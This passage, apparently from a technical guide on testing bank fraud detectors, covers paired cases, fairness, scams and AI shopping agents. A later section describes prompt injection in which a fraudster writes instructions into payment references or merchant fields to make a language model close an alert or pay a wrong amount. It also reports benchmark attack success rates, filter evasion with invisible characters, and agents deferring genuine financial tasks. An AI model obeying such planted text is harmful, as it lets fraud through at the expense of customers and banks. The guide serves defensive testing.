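|---|---|---|
| 16–22 March | 0.190 | 0.175 |
| 23–29 March | 0.288 | 0.303 |
| 30 March–5 April | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| 6–12 April | 0.256 | 0.273 |
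| 13–19 April | 0.131 | 0.126 |
| Average | 0.199 | 0.204 |

The average gain is small compared with the weekly changes, so it could be due to chance. Lucas and colleagues also warn that it might disappear in a detector with stronger inputs, such as aggregated features. However, the experiment wasn't a very good test of the idea, because the last two test weeks fell in the school holidays and the weeks used to train those models contained no school-holiday weekdays. Training on a full year would be a fairer test.

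The method is more convincing as a way to choose what to test. A bank can run it on each new day's payments and look closely at any day that doesn't resemble any day in the training data.

### Paired cases

A paired case is two copies of a payment that differ in one circumstance. Before running the test, the tester writes down whether the decision should change.

The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a method for software whose correct output is hard to determine. Mu et al. (2025), in *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing*, explain that it checks whether two outputs have a known relationship, rather than whether each is correct. For example, if a function should satisfy *f*(*x*) = −*f*(−*x*), a violation reveals a bug even if nobody knows the right value of *f*(*x*). Likewise, a tester may not know the right fraud score for a Lisbon bar bill, but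 can say that it should be lower when the cardholder's phone is in the bar than when it is elsewhere. Mu et al. tested deep-learning software, and little published work covers payments, so a bank will have to write its own relationships.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with a real payment whose outcome is known.
2. Change one circumstance and recalculate every input that depends on it.
3. Ask fraud specialists to write down the expected result.
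4. Score both versions with the whole detector, including its rules.
5. If the result is wrong, compare the inputs that the detector received for the two versions.

The scores below are invented. As before, the issuer refers payments that score between 0.6 and 0.9 and declines those above 0.9.

| Payment | Version A | Version B | Expected result | Scores (A, B) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
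| 1. €180 at a Lisbon bar, 1.40 a.m. | Cardholder's phone is in Lisbon | Phone is in Belgium | Accept A, refer B | 0.74, 0.74 | Fails: circumstance missing |
| 2. €90 of shoes in a Brussels shop | Last shop payment was in Brussels, an hour ago | Last shop payment was in Lisbon, 20 minutes ago | Accept A, decline B | 0.08, 0.93 | Passes |
| 3. €400 online order | Customer is 45 | Customer is 65 | Same decision | 0.57, 0.66 | Fails: wrong weight |
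| 4. €5,000 transfer to a new payee | No phone call | Customer is on a call throughout | Accept A, refer B | 0.31, 0.38 | Fails: wrong weight |
| 5. €60 grocery order | Customer places it | Customer's registered AI agent places it, within the agreed limit | Accept both | 0.05, 0.91 | Fails: meaning changed |
| 6. €700 hotel booking abroad from a new device | Customer's usual phone bought a flight there last week | The new device bought a flight there ten minutes ago | Accept A, refer B | 0.22, 0.25 | Fails: easy to imitate |

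In pair 1, the inputs are identical because the issuer does not receive the phone's location. In pairs 3 and 4, the inputs differ, but the model responds too much or too little to the difference. In pair 5, the model correctly learned that most orders placed by software were fraudulent last year, but this is no longer true. The error looks like a wrong weight unless the tester checks last year's payments.

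Some expected results are matters of policy. Fraud may be more common among customers of a certain age, and the bank has to decide whether age alone can justify referring a payment. It should decide this before seeing the scores.

One pair of payments is weak evidence, so the tester should apply each change to several hundred payments and report how often the result is right. The altered records must also be feasible. For example, changing only the customer's age could create a 65-year-old with a youth account.

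The set should include some pairs that the detector cannot tell apart. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), a benchmark of fraud against AI agents that make payments, includes such a control. In one of its 20 types of fraud, the seller charges the full price but delivers a cheaper version of the service, which leaves no trace in the data. The detector flagged 4% of these cases and 6.5% of honest activity, as expected if it was only guessing. A much higher rate for the fraud cases would have suggested that the test data contained unintended clues.

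### Slices, later periods and unusual days

Paired cases show how the detector responds to a circumstance, but not how often it errs when that circumstance occurs in real payments. To find out, the tester measures recall and the false-positive rate on a slice of payments that share the circumstance, such as those made by new customers on public holidays. The tester should evaluate every slice at the threshold that the detector will use after deployment.

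Each slice needs enough frauds to measure the detection rate reliably. Srivastava and Paul calculate that a rate based on about 30 cases could be wrong by 19 percentage points in either direction, and that reducing this error to 10 points takes at least 97 cases. At the official EEA fraud rate for remote card payments, a slice would need about 143,000 payments to contain 97 frauds. Testers may therefore have to extend a small slice over several months or merge it with a similar one.

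The tester should also train on earlier payments and test on later ones, leaving a gap between the two for labels that arrive late. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) presents Bank Account Fraud, a set of six datasets for experiments of this kind. Each dataset covers eight months and contains a million synthetic bank account applications, which a generative model produced from a real bank's records. For each dataset, Jesus and colleagues trained 100 gradient-boosted models on the first six months and tested them on the last two.

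Some of the datasets contain deliberate drift. In one, fraud is five to six times as common in one group of applicants as in the other during the training months, but equally common in both during the test months. The models did worse on it than on a similar dataset in which the difference persisted. Performance fell much further when two inputs that helped to identify fraud in one group stopped doing so after the sixth month. The best models on the ordinary dataset were not always the best on those with drift, so a bank that tests on one stable period may choose a model that performs poorly when fraud patterns change. Jesus and colleagues suggest repeating the test with later training and test periods.

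Unusual periods need a separate replay because an average over two months can hide one bad weekend. The tester should

1. list periods such as Christmas week, a major sale, an airport closure and a product launch
2. add any days that the day-sorting method finds unusual
3. remove those days from the training data
4. run the payments in their original order, with each customer's history as it stood at the time
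5. apply the investigators' real daily limit
6. compare both kinds of error with those of an ordinary week nearby.

A replay cannot show everything customers would have done. If the old detector declined a payment that the new one would accept, the records will not contain the purchases that might have followed.

### Differences between groups of customers

A fraud model's false alarms can fall unevenly across age groups. Jesus and colleagues tested models on the first Bank Account Fraud dataset, which has no added drift, and set each one to flag 5% of legitimate applications overall. The best-performing models flagged legitimate applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger ones. Given the group sizes, that implies rates of about 11% for the older group and 3% for the younger.

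Fraud was also twice as common among applications in the older group (1.8% against 0.9%), perhaps because fraudsters pose as older people to get more credit. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision shows how much of the gap this can explain:

*f* = π/(1 − π) · (1 − precision)/precision · *r*,

where *f* is the false-positive rate, π the share of applications that are fraudulent and *r* the recall. If precision and recall were the same in both groups, doubling the fraud rate would roughly double the false-positive rate. The measured gap is larger, so the models must also have had higher recall or lower precision for older applicants.

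Pombal and colleagues use a version of this formula to show why a bank cannot equalise precision, false-positive rate and recall across groups with different fraud rates. Suppose precision is 10% in both groups, and the bank sets a separate threshold for each to give both a false-positive rate of 5%. Recall must then be about 30% for the older group and 61% for the younger one. Older applicants would face fewer false alarms, but fraudsters posing as older people would succeed more often. In an experiment on real applications, Pombal and colleagues gave one artificial group four times the fraud rate of the other. That group had more false alarms and fewer missed frauds with every type of model they tried.

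The error rate to equalise depends on what happens to the people flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that equal rates of missed cases may matter most when a screening test only triggers a second look, while equal false-positive rates matter for a decision to detain someone. By the same reasoning, a bank should worry most about unequal false-positive rates where the detector declines payments outright.

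These measurements concern account applications, and the public data is synthetic, so the gap may be larger or smaller for payments. Researchers have studied regional differences less. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) defines a comparison between customers from different continents, using simulated card payments. A bank can make the same comparison with its own records.

### Phones that fail the security check

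A customer can also lose a payment at the check that follows a suspicious score. In *Doing good by fighting fraud*, Din, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) studied Boxer, software that asks customers to prove they have their card by scanning it with a phone. Boxer ran in 496 apps on about 3.5 million phones. It read the card number on 85% of phones overall, but on 89% of iPhones and only 47% of Android phones, mainly because slower phones processed fewer images per second.

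Din and colleagues then built a faster scanner, Daredevil. The table shows the results on Android.

| Images processed per second | Boxer: share of phones | Boxer: success | Daredevil: share of phones | Daredevil: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 45% | 32% | 5% | 38% |
| 1 to 2 | 30% | 50% | 10% | 84% |
| 2 or more | 26% | 69% | 85% | 92% |
| All Android phones | – | 47% | – | 88% |

The redesign helped mainly by moving phones out of the slowest group. Phones that remained in that group still failed most of the time, which the new average of 88% doesn't show. The two scanners ran in different apps over different periods, so newer phones may account for some of the improvement. The company that made the scanner funded the research.

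In a three-month trial, an app used Daredevil to check 12,474 suspicious payments. Daredevil passed 7,612, of which 12 (0.16%) led to chargebacks. Din and colleagues call this percentage the false-negative rate, a term that normally means the share of frauds missed. The app's operator did not disclose how many of the 4,862 blocked payments were genuine. Phones that passed and phones that failed had similar speeds, which is reassuring, but a bank needs to know how many genuine customers are blocked on each type of phone.

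When a detector refers a customer for a check, the test should continue until the customer has paid or given up. Otherwise, the bank could find that the detector refers customers with cheap and expensive phones equally often, but miss that many customers with cheap phones cannot pass the check.

### Customers who authorise the fraud themselves

Authorised scams are a hard case because the customer, device and password are genuine. According to UK Finance figures cited in the Payments Association's *agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation*, purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, made up 71% of authorised push payment cases in the UK in 2024, and 85% of purchase scams began online.

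To find out how well the payment record distinguishes scams from genuine transfers, a tester can match each confirmed scam with a genuine transfer of similar size, to an equally new payee, from the same kind of device and at a similar hour. The tester then measures how often the detector gives the scam the higher score, where 50% is no better than guessing. For example, a detector might score the scam higher in 58% of 500 pairs. The tester then adds one piece of context, such as how recently the receiving account was opened, retrains the model and repeats the test on the same pairs. If the figure rises to 75%, that information is worth collecting. Both figures are probably slightly too low, because some of the "genuine" transfers will be scams that nobody reported.

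Sometimes only the customer can supply the missing fact. In an example from *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), bank staff ask about a $500 payment, and the customer explains that someone had demanded gift cards to prevent a shutoff, which the payment record doesn't show. The study describes software that learns 18 types of scam from victims' reports and tries to recognise them during customer-service conversations. *CASE* (2025) describes an AI system that collects details of scams from people who use digital payments. Such systems read text, so they also need the tests for language models.

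Much of the evidence comes too late to show whether a bank could have stopped the payment. *PreScam* (2026) notes that scam research mostly examines web pages and messages or relies on reports victims make afterwards. A tester who uses such reports should remove everything the bank learned after the money left, including that the customer had realised it was a scam.

The test should also cover what the bank does after a referral. When the bank asks what a transfer is for, a customer coached by a scammer may falsely say it is to pay a builder. The tester should run each scam twice, once with an honest answer and once with a coached one. A detector that stops the transfer only after the honest answer relies on information the scammer controls.

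### Purchases by AI agents

When an AI agent shops for a customer, several signals change meaning at once. The order comes from software, perhaps at an odd hour and from an unfamiliar device, all of which used to be good evidence of a bot.

Little public evidence shows how often detectors wrongly block genuine agents. Visa says merchants' bot detection can wrongly block them, and offers a protocol that lets approved agents identify themselves. Visa's *From bot to buyer* reports a 25% rise in malicious bot-initiated transactions over six months. Both claims are Visa's own, and neither includes an error rate for genuine agents. Banks have mostly issued warnings. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reports that a group of global banks fears the technology is outpacing consumer protection. According to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents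 Over Fraud Risks* (2026), Royal Bank of Canada has decided to block such agents from its online banking. With a ban, the bank doesn't have to tell good agents from bad ones there, but customers who rely on an agent lose access.

The available experiments use simulated purchases. Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, added invented agents, spending limits and attacks to a synthetic payment dataset. The system detected every purchase outside an agent's permitted scope and 99.7% of cases in which an attacker impersonated an agent. It caught only 72% of compromised agents, which are genuine agents that an attacker has manipulated or taken over. The difference makes sense because a purchase outside the permitted scope breaks a rule that the system checks, while a compromised agent may still have the right identity and stay within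 its limit. Ogunsusi says the results still need validation on real purchases by agents.

Srivastava and Paul based their simulation on records of real payments by agents, but the median payment was only $0.007, and most of the payments came from one agent. The researchers work for Gordon AI and built the detector they tested, yet their results are mostly unfavourable to it. The detector did no better than chance on eight of the 20 types of fraud.

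The detector caught only 3% of cases in which a genuine seller overcharged an agent by 15–70%. But 14.6% of honest purchases also cost over 15% more than quoted, because prices changed between the quote and the payment. Srivastava and Paul estimate that catching more of the overcharging would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic. This is another unavoidable error, since price alone cannot separate overcharging from honest price changes. Evidence that the seller had raised its price for everyone might help distinguish them.

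A bank can begin with one ordinary purchase and test it in four versions:

- The customer places the order.
- The customer's registered agent places it within the agreed limit.
- Other software claims to be that agent.
- The registered agent places it after reading a malicious instruction on a web page.

The detector should accept the first two and stop the third. The fourth may have the same payment record as the second. If so, the bank should record the failure as undetectable with its present data, though it may be able to get the missing information from the company that runs the agent.

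### Repairs that create new errors

Reducing errors in one context can increase them in another. Adding the type of day improved the Belgian detector's results in three of the weeks tested and worsened them in two. Equalising false alarms between age groups can let more fraud through in one of them. Similar trade-offs can arise when the number of investigators is fixed. Suppose the invented issuer's staff check the 300 highest-scoring payments a day, and 60 of those are by travellers. If the issuer lowers travellers' scores enough to take all 60 out of the queue, staff will check 60 other payments instead. Some will be frauds that staff would otherwise have missed, but others will be genuine purchases at home that would otherwise have gone through without delay.

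Fraudsters have a reason to imitate any circumstance that lowers the score. Suppose that, of the 1,000 Lisbon payments, 600 of the 900 legitimate ones and 5 of the 100 frauds followed the purchase of a flight to Portugal on the same card. On past data, under 1% of the payments accepted by a rule that allows payments after such a purchase would be fraudulent. If fraudsters learn of the rule and buy a cheap ticket before 45 more fraudulent payments, the fraudulent share of accepted payments rises to almost 8%. The rule has caused concept drift, which a test on past payments could not have revealed.

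The tester should therefore record who can create each circumstance that lowers the score, and at what cost. A flight bought on the customer's usual phone a week ago is harder to fake than one bought on a new device ten minutes ago, so the correct decisions in pair 6 of the table differ. The tester can then add the cheapest imitation of a circumstance to several hundred frauds that the detector stops and count how many now pass. If adding a €20 ticket purchase lets 80 of 400 through, a ticket purchase alone should not lower the score.

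## Testing language models that read payments and alerts

A language model reads a payment as text, and a fraudster may have written some of that text. The model's verdict can also depend on how the bank words the prompt and which other records it includes. Banks that use language models in fraud work therefore need to run some tests that other detectors do not require.

### Where language models enter fraud work

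Language models are too slow to check every payment. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared them with conventional name-matching software on 2,756 pairs of organisation names or addresses. On average, the larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms and found 11% more true matches, but took over 10,000 times as long. They suggest using a language model only for pairs on which simpler software gives an uncertain result. This cut the running time by 45% without reducing accuracy. Another language model wrote the difficult pairs in the test, which may have made them easier for language models to judge.

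Most documented uses of language models come after simpler software has raised an alert, or when a customer opens an account. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) lists systems that process identity documents, screen customers' names, search for news about them, draft reports of suspicious activity and sort money-laundering alerts. The studies of systems in production all use private data, so outsiders cannot check their results.

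Name screening has the best public evidence. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), from a supplier of sanctions data, explains that language models can use background information about a person, which older name-matching software ignores. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) released 756,000 pairs of records that analysts had labelled as referring to the same entity or to different ones. A rule-based matcher scored 91.3%, while the best language models scored 98–99%. The language models' remaining errors were mostly in names converted from one script to another.

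### Laundering patterns and bookkeeping entries

The evidence is weaker when a model has to judge whether activity is suspicious. *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection* (Pirmorad, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could identify transfers that were part of a laundering scheme from text descriptions of the transfers and the accounts around them. The prompt included eight worked examples of laundering and four of normal activity. On 2,000 simulated transfers, half of them laundering, GPT-4o classified 63.7% correctly, with 62.7% precision and 67.7% recall.

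These figures imply that it flagged about 40% of the legitimate transfers. If one transfer in 1,000 were laundering, only about one flag in 600 would be correct. Pirmorad proposes using the language model only on cases where a cheaper model is unsure, but did not test it on such cases in the experiment.

GPT-4o identified simple patterns best. It found 80% of "fan-out" cases, in which one account sends money to many others, but only 54% of cases with a random structure. Its explanations also need checking, because in the sample answer that Pirmorad prints, GPT-4o calls the activity fan-out but describes one account repeatedly paying only one other.

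*AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on bookkeeping entries, including their free-text notes. The table shows results for 5,000 simulated entries, 50 of them anomalous. Isolation Forest, an older algorithm, flags records that are easy to separate from the rest.

| Method | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' rules | 50 | 942 | 5% |
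| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 | 23% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 49 | 711 | 6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 10% |

The larger Mistral model raised nearly 60 times as many false alarms as the smaller one, so a bank cannot assume that a bigger model is better. The precision figures here are calculated from the counts. Kadir and colleagues report much higher figures, such as 53% for the auditors' rules, apparently because they average precision on anomalies with precision on normal entries.

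A second experiment used a real company's ledger, which had no fraud labels. The researchers labelled the entries using auditors' rules, so the scores measure agreement with those rules, which may be wrong. The prompt normally included whether Isolation Forest had flagged each entry. Gemma 7B wrongly flagged 0.7% of normal entries with this hint and about 40% without it, but two other models raised fewer false alarms without it. A bank that puts a detector's result in the prompt should test its own model with that result missing and with it wrong.

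### How an outsider's text becomes an instruction

In prompt injection, a language model treats text supplied by an outsider as an instruction. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to how these models receive input. The bank's instructions, the investigator's question and the payment record all arrive as one sequence of text. Markers separate the parts, but the model can still act on a command in the payment record. For example, a fraudster might use a payment's reference field to say that the bank has already approved the payment and to tell the model to close the alert.

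To find where this could happen, a tester can trace who writes each piece of text in a payment file.

| Text the model reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Payment reference or message | The payer |
| Account name, postal address, email address | The customer, or a thief using a false identity |
| Merchant name and product description | The merchant |
| Invoice, receipt or identity document | The supplier or customer |
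| Dispute claim, or answer to the bank's question | The customer, perhaps coached by a scammer |
| News article or company website | Almost anyone |
| Notes on earlier alerts | Bank staff, who may have quoted any of the above |

A stranger can add text to someone's payment history by sending them a transfer, so a victim's records can contain a fraudster's text. Amounts, dates and country codes carry little risk if the software enforces their format, because those formats can't hold a sentence.

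The test text should stay within each field's real length limit and use only its permitted characters. Zeng and colleagues' survey of attacks on financial AI describes injections that use invisible characters or look-alike letters to get past filters. The tester should therefore examine the text as it reaches the model, after every conversion.

### Success rates on banking tasks

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested seven models as agents that use software tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to set up a regular payment for the amount they usually pay for Spotify. The agent looks up recent transfers, and the subject line of one contains an injected instruction. The instruction might be to do something unrelated, such as change a password; to make a small error, such as dating the payment one day late; or to make a harmful change, such as paying 51 instead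 of 50.

The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. The results pool all four areas.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Small error | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
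| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

Meta-SecAlign's developers trained it specifically to resist injection, yet small errors still got through in over a fifth of cases. The columns are not fully comparable, because an attack with an unrelated goal counted as a success only if it took effect in the simulated system, while the other attacks usually only had to make the agent request the wrong action. The attackers also did not adapt their text to each model, so a persistent fraudster might succeed more often.

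The gap between the first two columns matters for alert review, where a fraudster wants an ordinary-looking but wrong answer, such as "genuine" instead of "suspicious". This is closer to a small error than to a changed password, so a low score on the usual unrelated goals should not reassure a bank much. Gong and colleagues did not test alert review itself.

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 31 simulated financial workplaces and counted an attack as successful if it led to a forbidden change in the records. On payment tasks, success rates ranged from 6.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 41.1% against two Qwen models. On compliance and money-laundering tasks, they ranged from 11.5% to 52.1%. These averages are weak evidence about payment notes, because only a quarter of the attacks were prompt injections. The others included role play, false claims of authority and emotional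 appeals. Against Qwen3-Max, the weakest model overall, the two injection techniques succeeded 38% and 65% of the time across all the workplaces.

The *FinVault* results also show why testers should try several techniques on each vulnerability. Only 6.7% of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but at least one of the eight techniques worked on 26% of the planted vulnerabilities.

An attack success rate of zero can also be misleading. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes trials in which no injection succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions. The agent had often put off financial actions because the request lacked detail, so the researchers told it that it had enough information to act. A bank should report how many genuine tasks the agent completes alongside its resistance to attack. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that many tests of defences use tasks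 an agent can complete without relying on outside text. A defence that suppresses such text looks good in these tests, even though some agents need to read it, such as those that review invoices.

### Wrong answers without an attacker

Language models also make context-dependent errors when nobody is attacking them. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examined 900 runs of three models working with files and databases. Irrelevant data sometimes led a model to the wrong conclusion, and when a model could not find a requested item, it sometimes substituted a plausible alternative. None of the tasks involved fraud, but the same errors could lead a model to judge a customer by somebody else's payments.

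Kadir and colleagues warn that small changes in phrasing can alter a model's verdict. The order in which records appear can also affect it, and the same prompt may produce different answers on different runs. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) measured these differences between runs in financial tasks and found that larger models were less consistent. Inconsistent answers are a problem for auditors, who may need to reproduce a decision.

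Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Setting it to zero usually makes answers more consistent, but Gong and colleagues could not do this for two of their seven models, because Claude Opus 5 does not accept a temperature setting and Kimi K3 requires a value of 1.

Some changes to an alert should change the model's verdict. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, changed one important fact in a simulated money-laundering alert, such as a link to a high-risk account, and checked whether the verdict and its stated reasons changed to match. Their system scored 0.98 for citing valid evidence but only 0.76 on these checks. A model can therefore cite a real record to support a verdict that does not depend on that record.

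A repeat-and-vary test combines these ideas. It extends the paired tests for payment records to the text around them:

1. Collect several hundred past alerts with known outcomes, both fraudulent and genuine.
2. Run each one ten times without changing anything, and record how often the verdict differs from the most common one.
3. Make one change at a time and run each version ten times as well.
4. Compare the most common verdicts before and after each change.
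5. Check the stated reasons against the records, including whether the model still cites a fact that the tester removed.

Repeating each test matters because the model's answer can vary between runs, and a single run won't show this. Even ten runs have a 35% chance of missing an error that occurs 10% of the time.

The invented results below are for 200 alerts. Running the whole set again unchanged altered the most common verdict on four of them, which gives a baseline for judging the effect of each change.

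| Change | Correct response | Alerts with the correct response |
|---|---|---|
| None (second set of ten runs) | Same verdict | 196 |
| Put the records in reverse order | Same verdict | 195 |
| Reword the bank's instructions without changing their meaning | Same verdict | 178 |
| Add ten payments from an unrelated account, clearly labelled | Same verdict | 166 |
| Reverse the deciding fact | Opposite verdict | 151 |
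| Remove a record the decision needs | Refer the case and name the missing record | 118 |
| Put an instruction to close the alert in the payment reference | Same verdict | 187 |

Reversing the order of the records made almost no difference beyond the baseline. The unrelated payments had a clear effect, so the bank should look for a fault in how its software selects records. The most serious weakness is that when a record was missing, the model gave a verdict on many alerts it should have referred. In the injection test, as in any evasion test, the tester should count fraudulent cases separately.

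### Names that lose their accents

In sanctions screening, missing a single match can break the law. Huyut tested three openly available models on the first review of sanctions alerts, using 12,200 invented customers and the British and EU lists. The bank's policy allowed the reviewer to clear an alert only if the birth date clearly conflicted with the list or the names were different. Minor date errors and alternative spellings were not enough to clear an alert.

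The models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 to a second reviewer, while a simple rule that checked the dates sent 24.4. But the models cleared 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people whose alerts they reviewed. One model's characteristic fault was treating small date errors as conflicts. Another's was treating reordered or misspelled names as different names, and the third's was clearing alerts that, according to its own reasoning, should have been passed on.

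The date rule should have missed none of the listed people, but at first it appeared to miss 1.8%, which made the models look about as safe as the rule. Huyut traced the misses to 21 invented customers whose "minor" date errors were really conflicts under the policy. The rule had correctly cleared them, but the test had counted this as a mistake. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody, and none of the models met the safety margin set before the experiment. A simple rule whose correct score is known in advance can therefore expose errors in the test.

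The largest losses of true matches occurred in the conventional name search, before the models received any input. The search failed to raise an alert for 31% of listed people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, so a test that starts with existing alerts would miss all of them.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) reports a similar failure at a Vietnamese bank. A screening agent handled 27 new customers in shadow mode, meaning it did not control the bank's decisions. It missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a conversion rule dropped the diacritics (accents and other marks) from Vietnamese names. A simulation check later found the fault.

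Removing accents can be legitimate, and Huyut's screening software does it to simplify names before comparing them. Problems can arise if the software treats the customer's name and the listed name differently, though Tuan and Sanyal do not explain exactly what went wrong. The case is too small to give an error rate, but it suggests an easy test. Testers can write listed names with and without their accents and check that both versions raise an alert.

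### Scenarios generated from an industry's rules

Tuan and Sanyal use the case to argue for generating tests from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts, rules and roles. For example, if a rule requires banks to report cash transactions over $10,000, the method would produce tests with amounts just above and just below that limit.

The researchers compared four ways of asking a language model to write test scenarios. The first gave it only the agent's role and industry. The second combined five personas (invented users) with six types of situation. The third added passages of text retrieved from the ontology, and the fourth supplied the ontology in structured form. Each method produced 450 scenarios, 1,800 in total, for finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and for banking and insurance in Vietnam. They checked the scenarios against 125 legal requirements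 and 25 planted faults.

| Method | Requirements covered | Faults a scenario should reveal | Faults revealed when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role and industry only | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| Personas | 33.1% | 57% | 53% |
| Retrieved text | 45% | 64% | 57% |
| Structured ontology | 48.3% | 55% | 40% |

The ontology clearly covered more requirements than the personas, and the same was true when two other models wrote the scenarios. Its lead over the other two methods was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. It had the lowest fault detection rate when the scenarios were run, although the results varied between models.

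Most of the ontology's average lead over the plain prompt came from healthcare, where coverage was 59% with the ontology and 31% with the plain prompt. In the two areas closest to payments, the plain prompt did slightly better, with 40% against 39% for US financial technology and 53% against 49% for Vietnamese banking. A payment firm therefore has little reason to build an ontology only to generate tests.

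Combining methods looks more promising. In Vietnamese banking, only the retrieved text led to scenarios on verifying customers' identity, and only the ontology led to scenarios on splitting cash payments to avoid a reporting limit. Even the best method left more than half of the requirements untested, so staff still need to compare the scenarios with the full list of requirements.

### When a language model marks the test

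Tuan and Sanyal used Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the main set of scenarios, to decide which requirements and faults the scenarios covered. Language models used as judges can favour their own work, longer answers or answers in a certain position. With the ontology, Claude's scenarios covered 48.3% of requirements, compared with 40.3% for Gemma's and 30.1% for Qwen's. Claude may have written better scenarios or marked its own more generously, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. No human experts checked the marks. Tuan also designed the ontology and the list of requirements, and founded the company that sells the system.

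Gong and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, against the majority view of three experts on 300 attack records. It agreed with the majority on 91% to 93% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance in which 1 is perfect, was 0.78 to 0.85. These are good results, but the records came from tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents, not from banking.

Even a judge this accurate can distort a low error rate. If *p* is the true share of wrong answers, *s* the share of wrong answers that the judge catches and *e* the share of right answers that it marks as wrong, then

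measured error rate = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*.

Suppose the judge catches 90% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. If a repair halves a model's true error rate from 4% to 2%, the measured rate falls by only about a fifth, from 8.4% to 6.7%. To correct for this, experts can mark a random sample of the answers the judge accepted and another of those it rejected, then use the results to estimate *s* and *e*.

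Many decisions do not need a judge, because ordinary software can check whether an agent closed an alert, sent money to the right account or quoted the correct birth date. Gong and colleagues used exact matching for their agents' actions and used a judge only for written answers. A bank can do the same, and can choose a judge from a different developer than the model under test.

The judge may also read the fraudster's text. Wang and colleagues list several attacks that change the scores models give when they evaluate other work. A tester can inject text into answers that experts have already marked and see whether the judge's marks change.

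## Repairing the detector and testing it again

The right repair depends on why the detector failed. For example, retraining on more payments cannot help the detector tell a tourist from a thief if their records are identical. Any repair can also change decisions that were right before, so the bank has to test the whole detector again.

### Matching the repair to the failure

| Cause of the failure | Repair | Main cost |
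|---|---|---|
| The software has a fault, such as an out-of-date count | Correct the software | Staff time, plus retraining if the model learned from faulty values |
| The detector has no data on the deciding circumstance | Obtain the data and retrain | The price of the data, customers' privacy, and a new input that may be blank or faked |
| The model gives a circumstance the wrong weight | Add training examples of it, or change the type of model | Possible new errors in other slices |
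| A circumstance has changed its meaning | Retrain on recent payments | Many recent fraud labels have yet to arrive |
| The model relies on inputs that a fraudster can change | Rely more on inputs outside the fraudster's control | Some real evidence of fraud |
| Small changes disguise many kinds of fraud | Train the model on attacks | Computing time, and usually some loss in detecting ordinary fraud |
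| Fraudsters have one narrow, well-understood route | Add a rule | False declines among honest customers who match it |
| Fraudsters learn from repeated attempts | Limit the attempts | Honest customers who mistype a number and try again |
| Fraud and genuine payments look the same | Refer the case or ask the customer | Investigators' time and a delay |

To measure how much less fraud it would catch by relying less on changeable inputs, a bank can train a second model without them. In the experiment by Kireev and colleagues, for example, a thief could change the device type and email domain for $0.30. If a model without those two inputs catches nearly as much ordinary fraud and resists attack much better, the bank should probably drop them.

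*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to score input features. A feature scores highly if shuffling its values greatly reduces the model's accuracy but adding a little random noise to them does not. The score doesn't reflect who controls the feature, so a bank would also need its mutability mask.

Limits on repeated attempts work against attackers who can see only whether a payment passed. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that defending against such attackers requires tracking repeated queries as well as strengthening the model. A bank should count attempts by device and delivery address as well as by card, because a thief can reset a per-card count by switching cards.

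### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds disguised frauds to the training data with their correct label. In its standard form, it looks for the model settings θ that solve

min over θ of E[max over allowed *x*′ of ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *y*)],

where *x*′ is an altered version of a training record, *y* is the correct label and ℓ is the model's error. The inner part finds the most damaging alteration of each record, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce the resulting errors. For a fraud detector, the procedure is:

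1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
2. Take some of the frauds in the training data and search for altered versions that the model scores as safe.
3. Add the altered versions to the training data, labelled as fraud.
4. Update the model.
5. Attack the updated model and repeat until its results on separate, freshly attacked data stop improving.

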